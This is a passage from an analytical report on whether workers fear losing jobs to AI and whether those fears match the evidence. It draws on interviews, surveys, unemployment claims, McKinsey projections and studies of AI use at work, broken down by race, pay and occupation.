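Most of the queer artists made little or no money from their art, and losing the work would mean more to them than losing income. Five used the word "soul" to explain what they thought AI-made art lacked or human art contained. They were not against machines in general. One embroiderer considered machine embroidery a legitimate craft because people who do it don't pretend to have sewn by hand, but she objected to people passing AI images off as their own work.

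Participants who refused to use AI did so partly out of solidarity. The same embroiderer, who also writes fan fiction, once had ChatGPT explain a technical idea and felt she had betrayed the writers and artists whose work she valued. A science-fiction writer would never use AI for her stories but had used it to edit pitch letters. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* also describes harm to artists who have not lost work. One participant no longer posts art online for fear that companies will train AI on it. Others knew of artists who film themselves drawing so that nobody can accuse them of using AI.

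Two older residents of Ocean View feared for their place in the community. A 45-year-old woman said that if AI became smarter than people, "we will become valueless", because young people normally learn from their elders' mistakes. A 60-year-old woman wondered whether AI would replace older people and their wisdom. Neither was talking about paid work, so this is not the fear of job displacement that a poll would measure. The younger woman had this fear even though she described herself as very experienced with AI, while the older woman had no experience with it. Two people are too few to show whether experience with AI changes this fear.

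The Bangalore students did not expect to lose their craft, but they said a job gave them more than a wage. When Thakkar and colleagues asked them about a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, the students strongly opposed it. A 22-year-old mechanic said he would go mad at home without work and colleagues, even with free money. Skilled work also brought respect and improved their chances of a good marriage. If other disadvantaged workers feel the same, a promise to replace lost income would address only part of their fear.

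The stories by Black Americans were about losing everyday competence. In one, a student's AI assistant breaks down, and the student has to go back to a paper calendar, cook meals and ask people in the community for help. In another, a girl can't leave her room because the watch that runs her life is missing. Basoah and colleagues call this pattern "hopeful failure", because the characters rediscover their own abilities when the technology fails. They find it striking because they had asked for stories about a world where people and AI live in harmony.

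But the written instructions make the pattern less surprising. Whoever wrote the middle of a story had to describe a problem, with a hint that AI had played a significant part in it, and whoever wrote the end had to explain how the main character solved it. The stories are therefore weak evidence that participants expected AI to fail, but better evidence of what they thought people could fall back on, which was often each other and skills they had before AI. In the discussion afterwards, one woman said her generation could always return to pen and paper. None of the ten stories is about someone losing a job to AI.

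### Exclusion and the cost of catching up

Past exclusion from good work comes up in Bangalore, in Ocean View and, less directly, in the JFF interviews, but people drew different conclusions from it. The Bangalore students had worked hard to escape their parents' jobs and were confident that their new skills would last. Ocean View residents expected richer people to get most of the benefits of AI. The people JFF interviewed wanted Black Americans to learn about AI quickly so that they would not miss out again. So disadvantage alone seems a poor guide to whether someone fears AI.

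Many interviewees describe obstacles that would probably keep retraining from reaching them, though nobody in the published accounts says so outright. The Bangalore students watched instructional videos constantly, but most of what they found was in English or in a formal Kannada they did not use. Online courses offered no certificates for trades such as fitting or grinding, and in job interviews the students relied on paper certificates, preferably laminated. They thought employers should pay for any retraining that automation made necessary.

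In Ocean View, the main obstacle to using AI was money. One man asked whether he should spend 50 rand, about $3, on AI or on bread. Another participant, who worked at a school, said people in the township had no computers and could not afford bread every day. The township has one high school, and many pupils leave early to support their families. One group therefore designed a voice-operated learning tool that would work offline and speak Afrikaaps, the local variety of Afrikaans.

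Angel H. had already retrained at a coding boot camp for people of colour, and credited it with helping her overcome obstacles. She was concerned that there were too few such programmes for Black people. Basheer T., the 19-year-old entrepreneur, said that people from wealthier backgrounds tended to know more about AI. Neither the queer artists nor the Black Americans in the fiction workshops brought up retraining. It may have seemed less urgent to them because most of the Black Americans in the workshops had degrees and most of the artists did not depend on art for their living.

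### A way round gatekeepers

The JFF interviews contain the clearest accounts of AI helping people get past those who control access to money, work or the law. Maestro S., who runs the creative agency, used ChatGPT to prepare legal motions in a custody case, which he said saved him thousands of dollars in lawyers' fees. He was also working on a $10,000 project that he said he could not have taken on without AI. Basheer T. won a contract by showing a client what he could do with AI. Angel H. used ChatGPT to improve her CV and cover letters, though she feared that AI was also helping employers to reject her.

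People in Ocean View had similar hopes but had seen fewer results. A 23-year-old woman who had looked for work on Indeed and LinkedIn, mostly without success, wanted a tool that would write her CV as she talked and find jobs near her home. In the final workshop, residents designed a community chatbot that included a CV generator. The chatbot was only a design, and better CVs would not create more jobs nearby. Dancers had already benefited from TikTok, which they regarded as a form of AI because it brought their performances to audiences outside the township.

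The Bangalore interviews give reason for caution about such hopes. Job websites were also supposed to open up access to work, but the students found mostly vacancies for graduates. The forms had fields for school and college grades that did not apply to them, and the sites then marked their profiles as incomplete. Some students paid an internet café $3 to $6 per application because they didn't trust themselves to make it look professional. Others had heard of companies that demanded money before an interview. Many students relied on relatives and friends to find a good job instead.

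The queer artists did not describe AI as a way past gatekeepers, and for some it had created new barriers. The science-fiction writer said that some magazines had stopped taking open submissions because they were getting so many AI-generated stories. An unknown writer without an agent or contacts probably loses more from this than an established one.

### Why Black workers' fears are hard to find

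Job loss is not a theme in the published JFF stories or the fiction workshops, yet Black workers were more likely than white workers to tell Ipsos that AI would replace them. Some of this contrast comes from how participants were selected, and some from the questions they were asked, since neither the JFF project nor the workshops set out to examine fear of losing work.

*Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (Smith, Thompson and colleagues, August 2026) shows that computing researchers have seldom asked Black people what they want from AI. It compares 91 research papers with 28 public texts, including news articles, opinion pieces and think-tank reports. Most of the research papers tested AI models or data for bias. Only 14 involved Black communities in any way, and only four asked those communities what they needed. Three of the 91 were about economics, compared with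 ten about health.

Writers for the general public paid more attention to work. One warned that Black Americans were overrepresented in four sectors likely to see a lot of automation, and that they already had higher unemployment. Of the 28 public texts, 25 blamed present-day policies and institutions for AI's harms to Black people, and 21 blamed historical bias. Of the 91 papers, 55 blamed bias in the data used to train AI, and another 30 gave no cause. Thirteen of the public texts called for regulation, compared with at most five of the papers.

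Public writing about AI is consistent with the idea that Black workers fear it partly because of general job insecurity. But Smith and colleagues caution that journalists and institutions wrote these texts, which may not reflect what Black people think. They also searched only for computing papers, so they would have missed interviews that sociologists or labour economists published elsewhere. Their comparison is good evidence of a gap in computing research, but it can't show whether Black workers themselves cite job insecurity as a reason for their fear.

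### The same reasons in a larger sample

A survey can test whether people outside small groups give some of the same reasons. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, recruited 197 people through the research website Prolific, using quotas for ethnicity and age. They asked 100 participants whether developers should build AI to do each of five jobs, and asked the other 97 the same question about five personal uses related to health. Participants explained each answer in their own words and said what would change their mind.

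About 83% accepted an AI that does the work of an IT support specialist, 63% a telemarketer, 52% a lawyer and 38% a primary school teacher. The average across all five jobs was 59%, compared with 84% for health uses such as advice about diet. The researchers scored a yes as 1 and a no as −1, and these percentages are converted from their average scores.

When people said what would change their minds about AI in a job, they mentioned its effects on society about half the time, slightly more often than how well it worked. One participant would turn against an AI lawyer if it put too many human lawyers out of work. This fits the queer artists' concern for other people's jobs, though the category also includes other harms, such as relying too much on AI. An OpenAI model sorted the answers into categories and agreed only moderately with human readers on this one.

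Some participants also said that teaching needs a human touch or that AI would lack empathy, which resembles what the artists said about soul in their interviews. One would reject an AI teacher if schools used it to replace teachers and save money, and the artists had a similar fear about employers. There was also some hope that AI would make fairer decisions. The fifth job was the official who decides whether people qualify for government support. About three-quarters of the answers about this job mentioned fairness, and one participant thought AI might be less biased than a person.

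Mun and colleagues could not test the belief that manual work is safe from AI, because they deliberately chose jobs that involve little physical activity. They also did not ask people about their own jobs, so their results are about what people find acceptable, not whether they fear for their own jobs.

The researchers asked how often participants experienced discrimination in daily life. Willingness to accept AI in the five jobs was about 18 percentage points lower among people who experienced it often, after adjusting for characteristics such as race, gender, age and education. Black and white participants hardly differed across the survey as a whole. The discrimination result fits the idea that people who have been treated unfairly expect more unfair treatment from AI, but the evidence is weak. Only 100 people judged the jobs, so the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing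 to about 36 points. The researchers also tested so many characteristics that one result of this size could easily be due to chance.

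## Do the fears match the risks?

American workers expect to lose far more jobs to AI than they have lost to it so far. Their fear may still prove accurate, because it concerns the next few years, and young people's employment has already fallen behind in the occupations most exposed to AI. Low-paid and Black workers are more likely than others to expect AI to replace them, and forecasters also project higher risks for both groups, but the gaps in fear differ greatly in size from the gaps in projected risk.

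### Expected and actual losses

Workers in the survey by Hartley and colleagues put their two-year risk of job loss from generative AI at 20% on average, or 10.6% a year if the risk is the same in both years (1 − √0.8). In a 2024 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, workers gave themselves a 13% chance of losing their job for any reason in the next twelve months. A government survey shows that about 16% of workers actually lose a job in a year. Workers therefore expect to lose about two-thirds as many jobs to AI alone as they now lose to all causes together.

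Hartley and colleagues describe the 20% as slightly above the two-year rate of job loss from all causes. That is hard to reconcile with a one-year rate of 16%. If losses in the two years were independent, 29% of workers would lose a job at least once. The two-year rate could be below 20% only if mostly the same people lost jobs in both years.

Far fewer people attribute an actual job loss to AI. Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* covers 139 Americans who had lost a job in the year to mid-2025. About 9% said AI or automation had reduced the need for their role, and 4% said it had replaced them. If 16% of workers lose a job each year and 13% of those lose it to AI, then about 2% of all workers lose a job to AI each year, a fifth of what workers expect.

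The true figure could be much lower. Only 18 people in that sample blamed AI, and 1% of laid-off workers in Gallup's data named AI or automation as the main reason. In Dixon's *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?*, 3% of employed workers said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, which is less than 1% a year, though he missed people who were still out of work. Twice as many (6%) said they had got a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% said they had won a promotion they linked to it.

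Other measures of fear look less excessive. If 2% of workers lost a job to AI each year, about 10% would do so over five years. In Gallup's survey, 18% of employees thought it likely that technology would eliminate their job in that time. A minority of very high answers pulls up the 20% average, and some people may answer 50% when they mean they don't know.

Until March 2026, Hartley and colleagues put the question only to people who used AI at work. The average for all workers therefore depends on a forecast that runs until March 2028, while the labour-market data they compare it with end in 2025. The comparison shows that workers were not describing losses that had already happened, but it can't yet show that their forecast was wrong.

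### Job postings and layoffs by occupation

People often don't know why they lost a job, so economists also look for AI's effects by comparing occupations. If AI were destroying jobs, highly exposed occupations should have fared worse, relative to others, after the release of ChatGPT than before it. Hartley and colleagues tested this with a method called difference-in-differences:

$$y_{ot} = \alpha_o + \delta_t + \beta\,(D_o \times \text{Post}_t) + \varepsilon_{ot}$$

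Here *y* is an outcome, such as the log of the number of job postings, for occupation *o* in month *t*. *α* accounts for lasting differences between occupations, and *δ* accounts for anything that affects all occupations in a given month, such as a recession. *D* is the occupation's exposure to AI, Post is 1 from December 2022 and 0 before, and *ε* is the variation the model doesn't explain. The estimate of interest, *β*, measures how much more the outcome changed in occupations with higher exposure.

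The researchers converted exposure into predicted adoption, the share of an occupation's workers who would use AI if use depended only on exposure. They did not use actual adoption rates because struggling firms may push their staff to use AI. Job cuts at those firms would seem to result from AI even if the firms had already planned them.

Across 85 groups of occupations, a ten-point rise in predicted adoption was associated with 2.7% fewer job postings. The standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, was also 2.7, so the 95% range runs from 8% fewer postings to nearly 3% more. The share of workers moving from a job into unemployment each month rose by 0.14 percentage points, from a base of about 1.1%, with a standard error of 0.12. Neither change is statistically significant.

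The layoff result is compatible with more harm than "no significant change" suggests. The upper end of its range is an extra 0.37 points a month in an occupation with adoption ten points higher than another's. Over two years, that would amount to about 9 additional moves into unemployment per 100 workers. That is still less than half of the 20% that workers expect, but it would be a serious loss. The method would also fail to detect any harm that AI did equally to all occupations, because *δ* would absorb it.

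One version of the analysis did find a significant effect. When the researchers measured exposure with a score from Anthropic, based largely on what people use Claude for, the same ten-point rise was associated with 11% fewer postings. They discount this result because actual use may be highest where firms are already cutting costs. That objection is reasonable, but a score based on use may also be better at identifying occupations where AI is doing the work, not just those where it could. The postings data end in February 2025, so they can't show which interpretation is right.

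### What the 2026 data add

California's unemployment insurance system is the largest source of newer evidence on layoffs. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) sorted claims by how exposed each person's previous occupation was to AI. They found no statewide rise in claims from highly exposed occupations up to May 2026. Those occupations accounted for 30.3% of claims in 2023–2025, up from 27.8% in 2017–2019, but the increase could have been due to chance. California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) extends the series and shows about 49,800 claims a month from highly exposed occupations in the three months to October, 1.3% fewer than in the three months to September.

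Some groups did worse. After ChatGPT's release, unemployment claims rose and stayed high among graduates in occupations highly exposed to AI and among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technology companies were also laying off staff they had hired during the pandemic, so AI may explain only part of the rise. Hyman and colleagues checked whether their method could detect AI-related layoffs, and found clear spikes in claims after large layoffs that seemed connected with AI.

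However, the claims leave out several groups with little to fall back on. Self-employed people, including gig workers, do not qualify for the benefits, nor do many migrants without legal status or young people who have not earned enough. If they have lost work to AI, California's figures would not show it.

Employers have begun to blame AI for job cuts more often. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) counts 692,510 job cuts announced by US employers from January to November 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025. Employers attributed 142,393 of those cuts to AI, 160% more than a year earlier, according to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). Those AI-attributed cuts still amount to fewer than one in a thousand American workers. The November figures were more worrying, because *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today,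 2026) puts AI's share of that month's cuts at 28%, and the employers citing it included insurers and makers of consumer goods as well as technology companies. All these figures count announced plans, some of them years ahead, and a company may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales.

The strongest sign of harm is in hiring. The payroll study found employment of exposed 22- to 25-year-olds 19% behind that of their peers, up from 15% a year earlier. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that employment in this age group fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and June 2026 and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

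Google economists blamed the gap on interest rates, and other critics blamed overhiring in technology (Fortune, 2026). But the gap remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded technology firms and adjusted for interest rates and remote work, and it kept widening long after rates had peaked. It was also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. However, the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before people used AI widely, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. AI probably explains part of the gap, but how much is unknown.

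Weaker hiring had not caused a surge in graduate unemployment by the summer of 2026. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used a large government survey to follow graduates aged 22 to 25 through August. Their unemployment did not spike compared with previous summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. This was still true after including people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. The two studies can both be right, because a graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and takes a job in a bar counts as employed.

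The evidence on hiring fits the Annenberg poll, in which adults under 30 were far more likely to expect harm to jobs in general than to fear for their own. If employers are hiring fewer newcomers but keeping their current staff, both answers are reasonable.

### When an accurate fear looks unfounded

A fear of losing work can be accurate for years before anyone loses a job. The household-goods company Procter & Gamble plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, largely through automation. A worker there who estimates a 25% chance of losing her job by 2030 is being sensible, although some of the reduction may come from people who leave by choice. Researchers who looked only at layoffs up to 2026 would count her fear as unfounded.

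The delay could be longer if AI takes over jobs a few tasks at a time. Suppose a bookkeeper has ten tasks, and AI can do two of them one year, five the next and eight the year after. Her employer may keep her on to do the rest, then dismiss her when too little remains to fill a job. Her risk rises every year, but she appears in the layoff data only when she is dismissed.

The lack of losses so far can't show whether the fear is exaggerated, because a well-founded fear of future losses would look the same at this stage. Workers' record on ordinary job loss is a reason to take them seriously, since the 13% they expected was slightly below the 16% that usually occurs. But they have had decades of experience with recessions and closures, and almost none with AI. A better test would be to survey the same workers again in 2028 and see whether those who gave themselves a high chance of losing their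 job had lost it more often.

### McKinsey's projections by race and pay

The consulting firm McKinsey projects that Black and Latino workers are about 20% more likely than white workers to have to move to an entirely different occupation by 2035 (reported in Gioino, 2026, *As AI reshapes work, Black and Latino workers are 20% likelier*).

The projection builds on *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from McKinsey's research arm. The report estimates how much work automation could take over by 2035 and how much new work economic growth could create, then compares the resulting demand for labour in each occupation with today's. About 11 million people, or 7% of current employees, might have to change occupation. According to EconoTimes' *McKinsey says AI may widen US mobility gaps by race* (2026), McKinsey broke work down into activities across about 900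 occupations and used official employment and census data to see who does that work.

McKinsey expects automation to take over a similar share of hours in every racial group, but it expects the groups to differ in how many of those hours are "displaced" and how many are "augmented". McKinsey calls an hour displaced if the employer then needs less labour, and augmented if the worker uses the time saved for something else.

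| McKinsey's estimate | Black workers | Latino workers | White workers | Asian workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of automated hours displaced | 40% | 41% | 37% | 36% |
| Growth in total hours of work, 2025–2035 | 2.1% | 1.4% | 3.4% | 5.8% |

McKinsey considers a task more likely to be displaced if it is standard, easy to check and harmless when it goes wrong, and such tasks fill more of Black and Latino workers' hours. Its analysis also includes robots, which makes physical work relevant. White workers spend 26% of their hours on physical work, compared with 35% for Black workers and 39% for Latino workers. Losses in a few occupations can also affect one group disproportionately. For example, McKinsey projects that demand for mail sorters and processors will fall by more than half, and Black workers hold 37% of those jobs, about three times their share of the workforce.

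These forecasts come from McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on the changes it is predicting. Ramírez and colleagues describe their figures as "model outputs", not measurements, and give a range of 6 to 16 million people who might have to change occupation. McKinsey's forecasts have also changed. Quartz reported an earlier forecast in which 12 million people would have to change jobs by 2030, and workers in the lowest-paid jobs were up to 14 times as likely to be among them as those in the highest-paid. The new forecast puts the multiple for lower-wage workers at 7.6.

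Even if the forecast is right, the racial gap in risk is small in absolute terms. If 7% of all workers have to change occupation and Black and Latino workers are 20% more likely to do so, about 8% of them would have to change, compared with between 6% and 7% of white workers. The gap is a little over one percentage point in ten years. Yet Black workers were three times as likely as white workers to tell Ipsos that AI would replace them. On McKinsey's projection, Black workers have reason to be more afraid than white workers, but the gap in risk would justify only a small part of the gap in fear. The projection may understate the gap in risk because it is based on the jobs people hold now. If employers lay off Black workers before white workers in the same occupation, Black workers' risk is higher than the projection implies.

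Across pay levels, by contrast, fear varies less than risk. Workers earning less than $50,000 were twice as likely as high earners to expect replacement, while McKinsey put their relative risk at 7.6 times. Low-paid workers may be too relaxed, or well-paid workers too anxious. The questions also differ, since a warehouse packer who expects a robot to take over may not think of it as AI.

### Exposure gives a different ranking

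The workers with the highest measured exposure to AI differ from those who most fear losing work to it. In *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers with higher wages*, Monroe (2025) finds that exposure rises with pay, though the result depends on how people use AI. Exposure also rises with education. In California, 46% of people claiming unemployment benefits after working in highly exposed occupations had a degree, compared with 6% of those from the least exposed. Pew found that white workers were more likely than Black workers to hold highly exposed jobs.

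McKinsey reaches a different ranking because it counts robots and tries to separate work that AI will replace from work that it will support. A lawyer and a data-entry clerk can have similar exposure, but if AI makes both faster, the lawyer may take on more cases while the clerk's colleague may be left with nothing to do. McKinsey's approach is closer to what workers fear, but it requires more guesswork. The early signs of harm fit the exposure measures better, since they appear among graduates and young people in office and technology jobs. This could change if robots become cheaper.

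Women face more risk than men by both approaches. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that women are more exposed to AI on average, and McKinsey had earlier forecast that women would be 1.5 times as likely as men to need a new occupation. There seem to be no comparable projections for disabled, transgender or nonbinary workers, so nobody can say whether their fears match their risks.

### Who could recover

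The harm from losing a job depends on what happens afterwards. In *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) looked at workers' savings, age, local job opportunities and range of skills. Of 37.1 million workers with high exposure to AI, 26.5 million were in occupations whose members could, on average, cope well with changing jobs. Another 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative work, were poorly placed to adapt, and 86% of them were women. These are averages for occupations, so a well-paid occupation can still include people with no savings.

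McKinsey's figures also suggest that low-paid workers would find it harder to recover. McKinsey says a worker has a direct path if a growing occupation needs similar skills, pays at least as well and requires little retraining. Among workers who may have to switch occupations, about 10% of those earning less than $38,000 a year have such a path, compared with almost 40% of those in the top wage bracket. Credentials are a common obstacle, as roughly 85% of growing jobs require one.

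Savings determine how long someone can wait for a suitable job. Black households have about 15% of the wealth of the median white household, according to Fortune (2024). Public support may not last long enough to make up for this gap. California, for example, pays unemployed people up to half their previous earnings, capped at $450 a week, for at most 26 weeks.

Two people with the same chance of losing their job can have very different reasons to worry. A simple measure is expected loss, the chance of losing the job multiplied by the cost of losing it. Suppose two Californians each earn $900 a week and have a 5% chance of losing their job. One would receive $450 a week in benefits and find similar work in eight weeks, losing $3,600. The other has not worked long enough to qualify for benefits and would need 26 weeks to find work, losing $23,400. Their expected losses are $180 and $1,170.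 The real difference could be greater, because someone without savings may also lose their home.

The racial wealth gap could justify a racial gap in worry about AI, but not in estimates of the risk. Ipsos asked workers what they thought AI would do to their job, not how they felt about it, so the wealth gap can't justify the racial gap in their answers.

By this reasoning, the clerical workers identified by Manning and colleagues have some of the best grounds for fear, because their work is highly exposed to AI and they have little to fall back on. About 5.2 million of them are women, yet in the Reuters poll women were no more likely than men to worry about a job loss in their household.

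## Are workers who use AI more or less afraid?

American workers who use AI at work are more afraid of losing their jobs to it than those who don't, and the heaviest users are the most afraid. This may be because they have seen what AI can do, or because people whose work AI can do are also the most likely to use it. Low-paid workers use AI far less than well-paid ones but seem more likely to expect it to replace them, so differences in use can't explain why fear varies with pay. In a small survey of freelancers in Kenya, heavier users were less afraid, though that could be due to chance.

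### The gap in use

In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, about 20% of workers with household incomes below $50,000 used generative AI for their job, compared with nearly half of those above $200,000. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, found a similar gap among more than 30,000 employees in Gallup's panel, as did Groundwork Collaborative's survey with Ipsos. *Who Benefits from AI?*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cites a poll of US and UK workers by the Financial Times and the research firm Focaldata that found an even wider gap.

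| Survey | What counts as use at work | Lower paid | Higher paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartley and colleagues | Any use of generative AI | About 20% (under $50,000) | Nearly 50% (over $200,000) |
| Gallup panel, early 2026 | Several times a week or more | 19% (under $48,000) | 46% ($180,000 or more) |
| Groundwork Collaborative, June 2026 | At least occasional use | About 50% (under $50,000 and no degree) | 80% (all graduates) |
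| Financial Times and Focaldata | Daily use | 16% ("lower earners") | Over 60% ("high earners") |

The Financial Times figures look too high. Straight Arrow News reports that only 13% of all employees in Gallup's survey used AI daily, which is below even the Financial Times' share for lower earners. But AI use rises with pay in all four surveys.

The gap in frequent use has been widening. Makridis found that the share of employees using AI at least several times a week rose from under 10% in 2023 to over 27% in early 2026. Most of the growth since 2024 has come from occasional users becoming frequent ones, which has left many non-users further behind. In a separate study by Gallup and two partners, 54% of employees had not used AI at work, as Chalfant reports in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (2026). AI users in that study were more likely to already hold good jobs, according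 to Jones in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (2026).

Low-paid workers who do use AI also seem to get less from it. According to Census Bureau figures cited by AEI, 53% of AI users earning more than $150,000 said it made them more productive, compared with 30% of those earning under $25,000. Many low-paid workers must therefore judge the threat from AI when they have barely used it or were not impressed when they did.

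This does not apply to every disadvantaged group. Hartley and colleagues found that Hispanic workers were the most likely to use AI at work, followed by Black workers, and that white workers were the least likely. Women used it less than men (28% compared with 38%).

### Users and non-users

In a survey by Hartley and colleagues, US workers who used AI at work put their chance of losing their job to it within two years at 25% on average, compared with 18% among those who didn't. The survey covered 25,146 workers, about 7,500 of whom used generative AI at work, in six quarterly rounds from December 2024 to March 2026. The researchers recruited them through Dynata, a company that supplies online survey respondents, and weighted the results by age, sex, education and race.

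Most users were not very afraid. Four in ten put the chance below 5%, and only one in ten put it above 50%.

The 7-point gap is inexact because users gave estimates from the second round onward, but non-users gave them only in the last. If the 25% is an average over all those rounds, it partly reflects how users felt in 2025. Other surveys found fear rising between 2025 and 2026, so comparing the two groups in the last round alone might show a larger gap. The survey also ended early for workers who had never heard of generative AI, so the 18% excludes them.

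Among AI users, those who spent more time using it were more afraid. Each extra ten hours of use a week was associated with a perceived risk 3.2 points higher (95% range about 2.5 to 3.9), a relationship very unlikely to be due to chance. This estimate compares people in the same broad occupational group, such as legal work or sales, and adjusts for gender, race, age and education.

But hours of use explain only a small part of the 7-point gap in perceived risk between users and non-users. The median user spent five hours a week with AI, which at this rate would add only 1.6 points. Either the first few hours raise perceived risk much more than later ones, or users differ from non-users in other ways.

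Fear also varied with what people used AI for. Hartley and colleagues compared the tasks of the more fearful half of users with those of the less fearful half.

| Task done with AI | More fearful half | Less fearful half |
|---|---|---|
| Technology design | 18.9% | 12.9% |
| Programming | 16.9% | 12.8% |
| Mathematics | 14.3% | 10.1% |
| Equipment maintenance | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| Writing | 33.9% | 48.5% |
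| Learning strategies | 17.3% | 21.3% |

The researchers' explanation is that people who use AI to draft text see it as a helper, while people who watch it write code or design a system see it doing the core of their job. But they did not ask people which tasks were central to their work, and their figures for individual occupations fit the explanation only if what counts as core depends on the job. Secretaries were among the heaviest users of AI for writing, and those who used AI put their risk at 28%. Lawyers used it for writing nearly as often but put their risk at 11%. Typing up letters may be most of a secretary's job, whereas a lawyer also has clients to advise. Software developers, at 26%, were hardly more afraid than the average user. The figure for secretaries comes from 26 people at most, so it is only suggestive.

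Careless answers could also produce some of this pattern. Respondents who click through a survey at random will tend to give a higher probability of job loss than honest respondents, most of whom give a low one. They will also tick unusual tasks such as equipment maintenance more often than honest users do, tick common ones such as writing less often, and may enter an implausible number of hours. The researchers' attention checks should have removed some of these people, but probably not all.

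### Frequent use and good management

Gallup's panel, a different sample, also links AI use to fear. Makridis compared people who used AI daily or several times a week with those who used it a few times a month or year. In most rounds between 2023 and early 2026, the frequent users were more than twice as likely to think it "very likely" that technology would eliminate their job within five years. The gap was widest in 2024, at 6.7 percentage points. Very few workers gave that answer, however often they used AI, so most frequent users still did not expect to lose their job.

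*The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears* (Makridis, 2026) estimates the gap at about 3 to 12.9 percentage points, depending on what else the analysis accounts for. All the estimates are positive, but they vary so much that the panel is better evidence that the link exists than of how strong it is.

The link between frequent AI use and fear was weaker in workplaces that treated people well. The increase in fear associated with frequent use was 6.8 points smaller among employees who gave the highest rating for being treated with respect than among other employees. In the model of respect with the most controls, frequent use was associated with 6 points more fear. If the two figures come from comparable models, the link disappears among workers who feel most respected. Feeling that the employer cares about one's wellbeing made a larger difference, 11.1 points in Gallup's article and up to 9 in the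 working paper. Good management hardly affected fear among people who seldom used AI.

Makridis concludes that managers can reassure people by explaining what AI means for their role. The pattern fits this conclusion, but other explanations are possible. Employers may show more respect to staff they intend to keep, in which case those workers are right to feel safe. Managers may also affect how people use AI. Makridis found that employees who trusted their leaders used AI more for learning and generating ideas, and less for automating routine work. Someone who uses a chatbot to learn a skill has less reason to feel replaceable than someone who uses it to process invoices. Gallup sells management advice, so it has an interest in finding that managers matter.

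### Why might users be more afraid?

The simplest explanation for the link is that people learn what AI can do by using it. A translator who has never tried a chatbot may assume that it makes clumsy mistakes. After a month of correcting its drafts, she may find that they need few corrections. Hartley and colleagues favour this account, which would mean that using AI causes the fear.

Experience could just as easily reassure people by revealing AI's limits. Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle?*, a paper from the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, tried to find out which effect was stronger. He used a Pew survey from December 2022 that asked people whether AI would have a major impact on workers in general and on themselves. His model, for 5,145 employed adults, was

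$$\text{personal} = \theta\,\text{societal} + \lambda\,\text{heavy} + \gamma\,(\text{societal} \times \text{heavy}) + \text{controls}$$

where *personal* is 1 if someone expected a major impact on themselves and 0 otherwise, *societal* is the same for workers in general, and *heavy* is 1 for people who used AI several times a day or more. If use makes a general threat feel personal, *γ* should be positive. If it gives people grounds to dismiss the threat to themselves, *γ* should be negative. If people always think themselves safer than others, whatever their experience, it should be zero.

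After reweighting light users to resemble heavy users, Ford estimated *θ* at 0.40, *λ* at almost zero and *γ* at 0.10. Among light users, people who expected a major impact on workers in general were 40 percentage points more likely than others to expect one on themselves. Among heavy users, the gap was 50 points. Heavy users were no more worried about workers in general, so heavier use seems to be associated with more concern for oneself but not for workers overall.

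This is weak evidence about today's AI tools. Pew did the survey about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, yet 35% of the workers counted as heavy users. Most of them must have been thinking of other technology, such as voice assistants or website recommendations. A "major impact" can also be good. Ford also adjusted for industry but not occupation, so his model does not distinguish between the jobs of a hospital's accountant and its porter.

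Working in an occupation exposed to AI could lead people both to use it and to fear it. A paralegal, for example, may use AI because her firm expects it and fear it because it can read contracts, so she would be afraid even if she had never used it. Jacobs found that 40% of white-collar workers were concerned about AI replacing them, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. In the Hartley survey, workers in more exposed occupations put their risk at 21%, compared with 16% for those in less exposed ones.

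This measure of exposure can't explain the whole gap between users and non-users. Suppose half of all workers are in the more exposed occupations and 35% of workers use AI. Even if every user had a more exposed job, 23% of non-users would have one too. The 5-point difference between more and less exposed occupations would then explain about 4 points (0.77 × 5) of the 7-point gap between users and non-users. It probably explains less, because many users work in less exposed occupations. A finer measure of exposure might explain more.

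Fear could also influence whether workers use AI. A bookkeeper who expects AI to threaten her job may start using it so that her employer sees her as someone who can work with it. *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (2026) treats workers' sense of threat as a possible predictor of whether they adopt AI. It also distinguishes the fear of losing a job from fears of losing skills, status or control over one's work. These fears may have opposite effects on use, since someone afraid of a layoff has a reason to practise with AI, while someone afraid of losing a skill has a reason to avoid it.

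Some fearful people avoid AI, as did several of the queer artists who worried about other artists' livelihoods. If most fearful people do this, their absence makes AI users look calmer as a group, and using AI raises fear more, or reduces it less, than the surveys suggest. If most instead take up AI to protect themselves, the opposite is true.

### What the comparisons can rule out

Hartley and colleagues compare people within the same occupational group, so heavy users can't be more afraid only because they work in, say, computing rather than construction. Their adjustments also make age and education unlikely explanations. But there are only 22 groups, so a single group can include quite different jobs. Office and administrative support, for example, includes both receptionists, who have to greet visitors, and payroll clerks, whose work is almost entirely on a screen. If payroll clerks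 use AI more and have more to fear from it, heavy users in that group would be more afraid even if using AI had no effect on anyone's fear.

These comparisons apply only to the number of hours among people who already use AI. The 7-point gap between users and non-users is a simple difference between averages, so any of the explanations could account for it.

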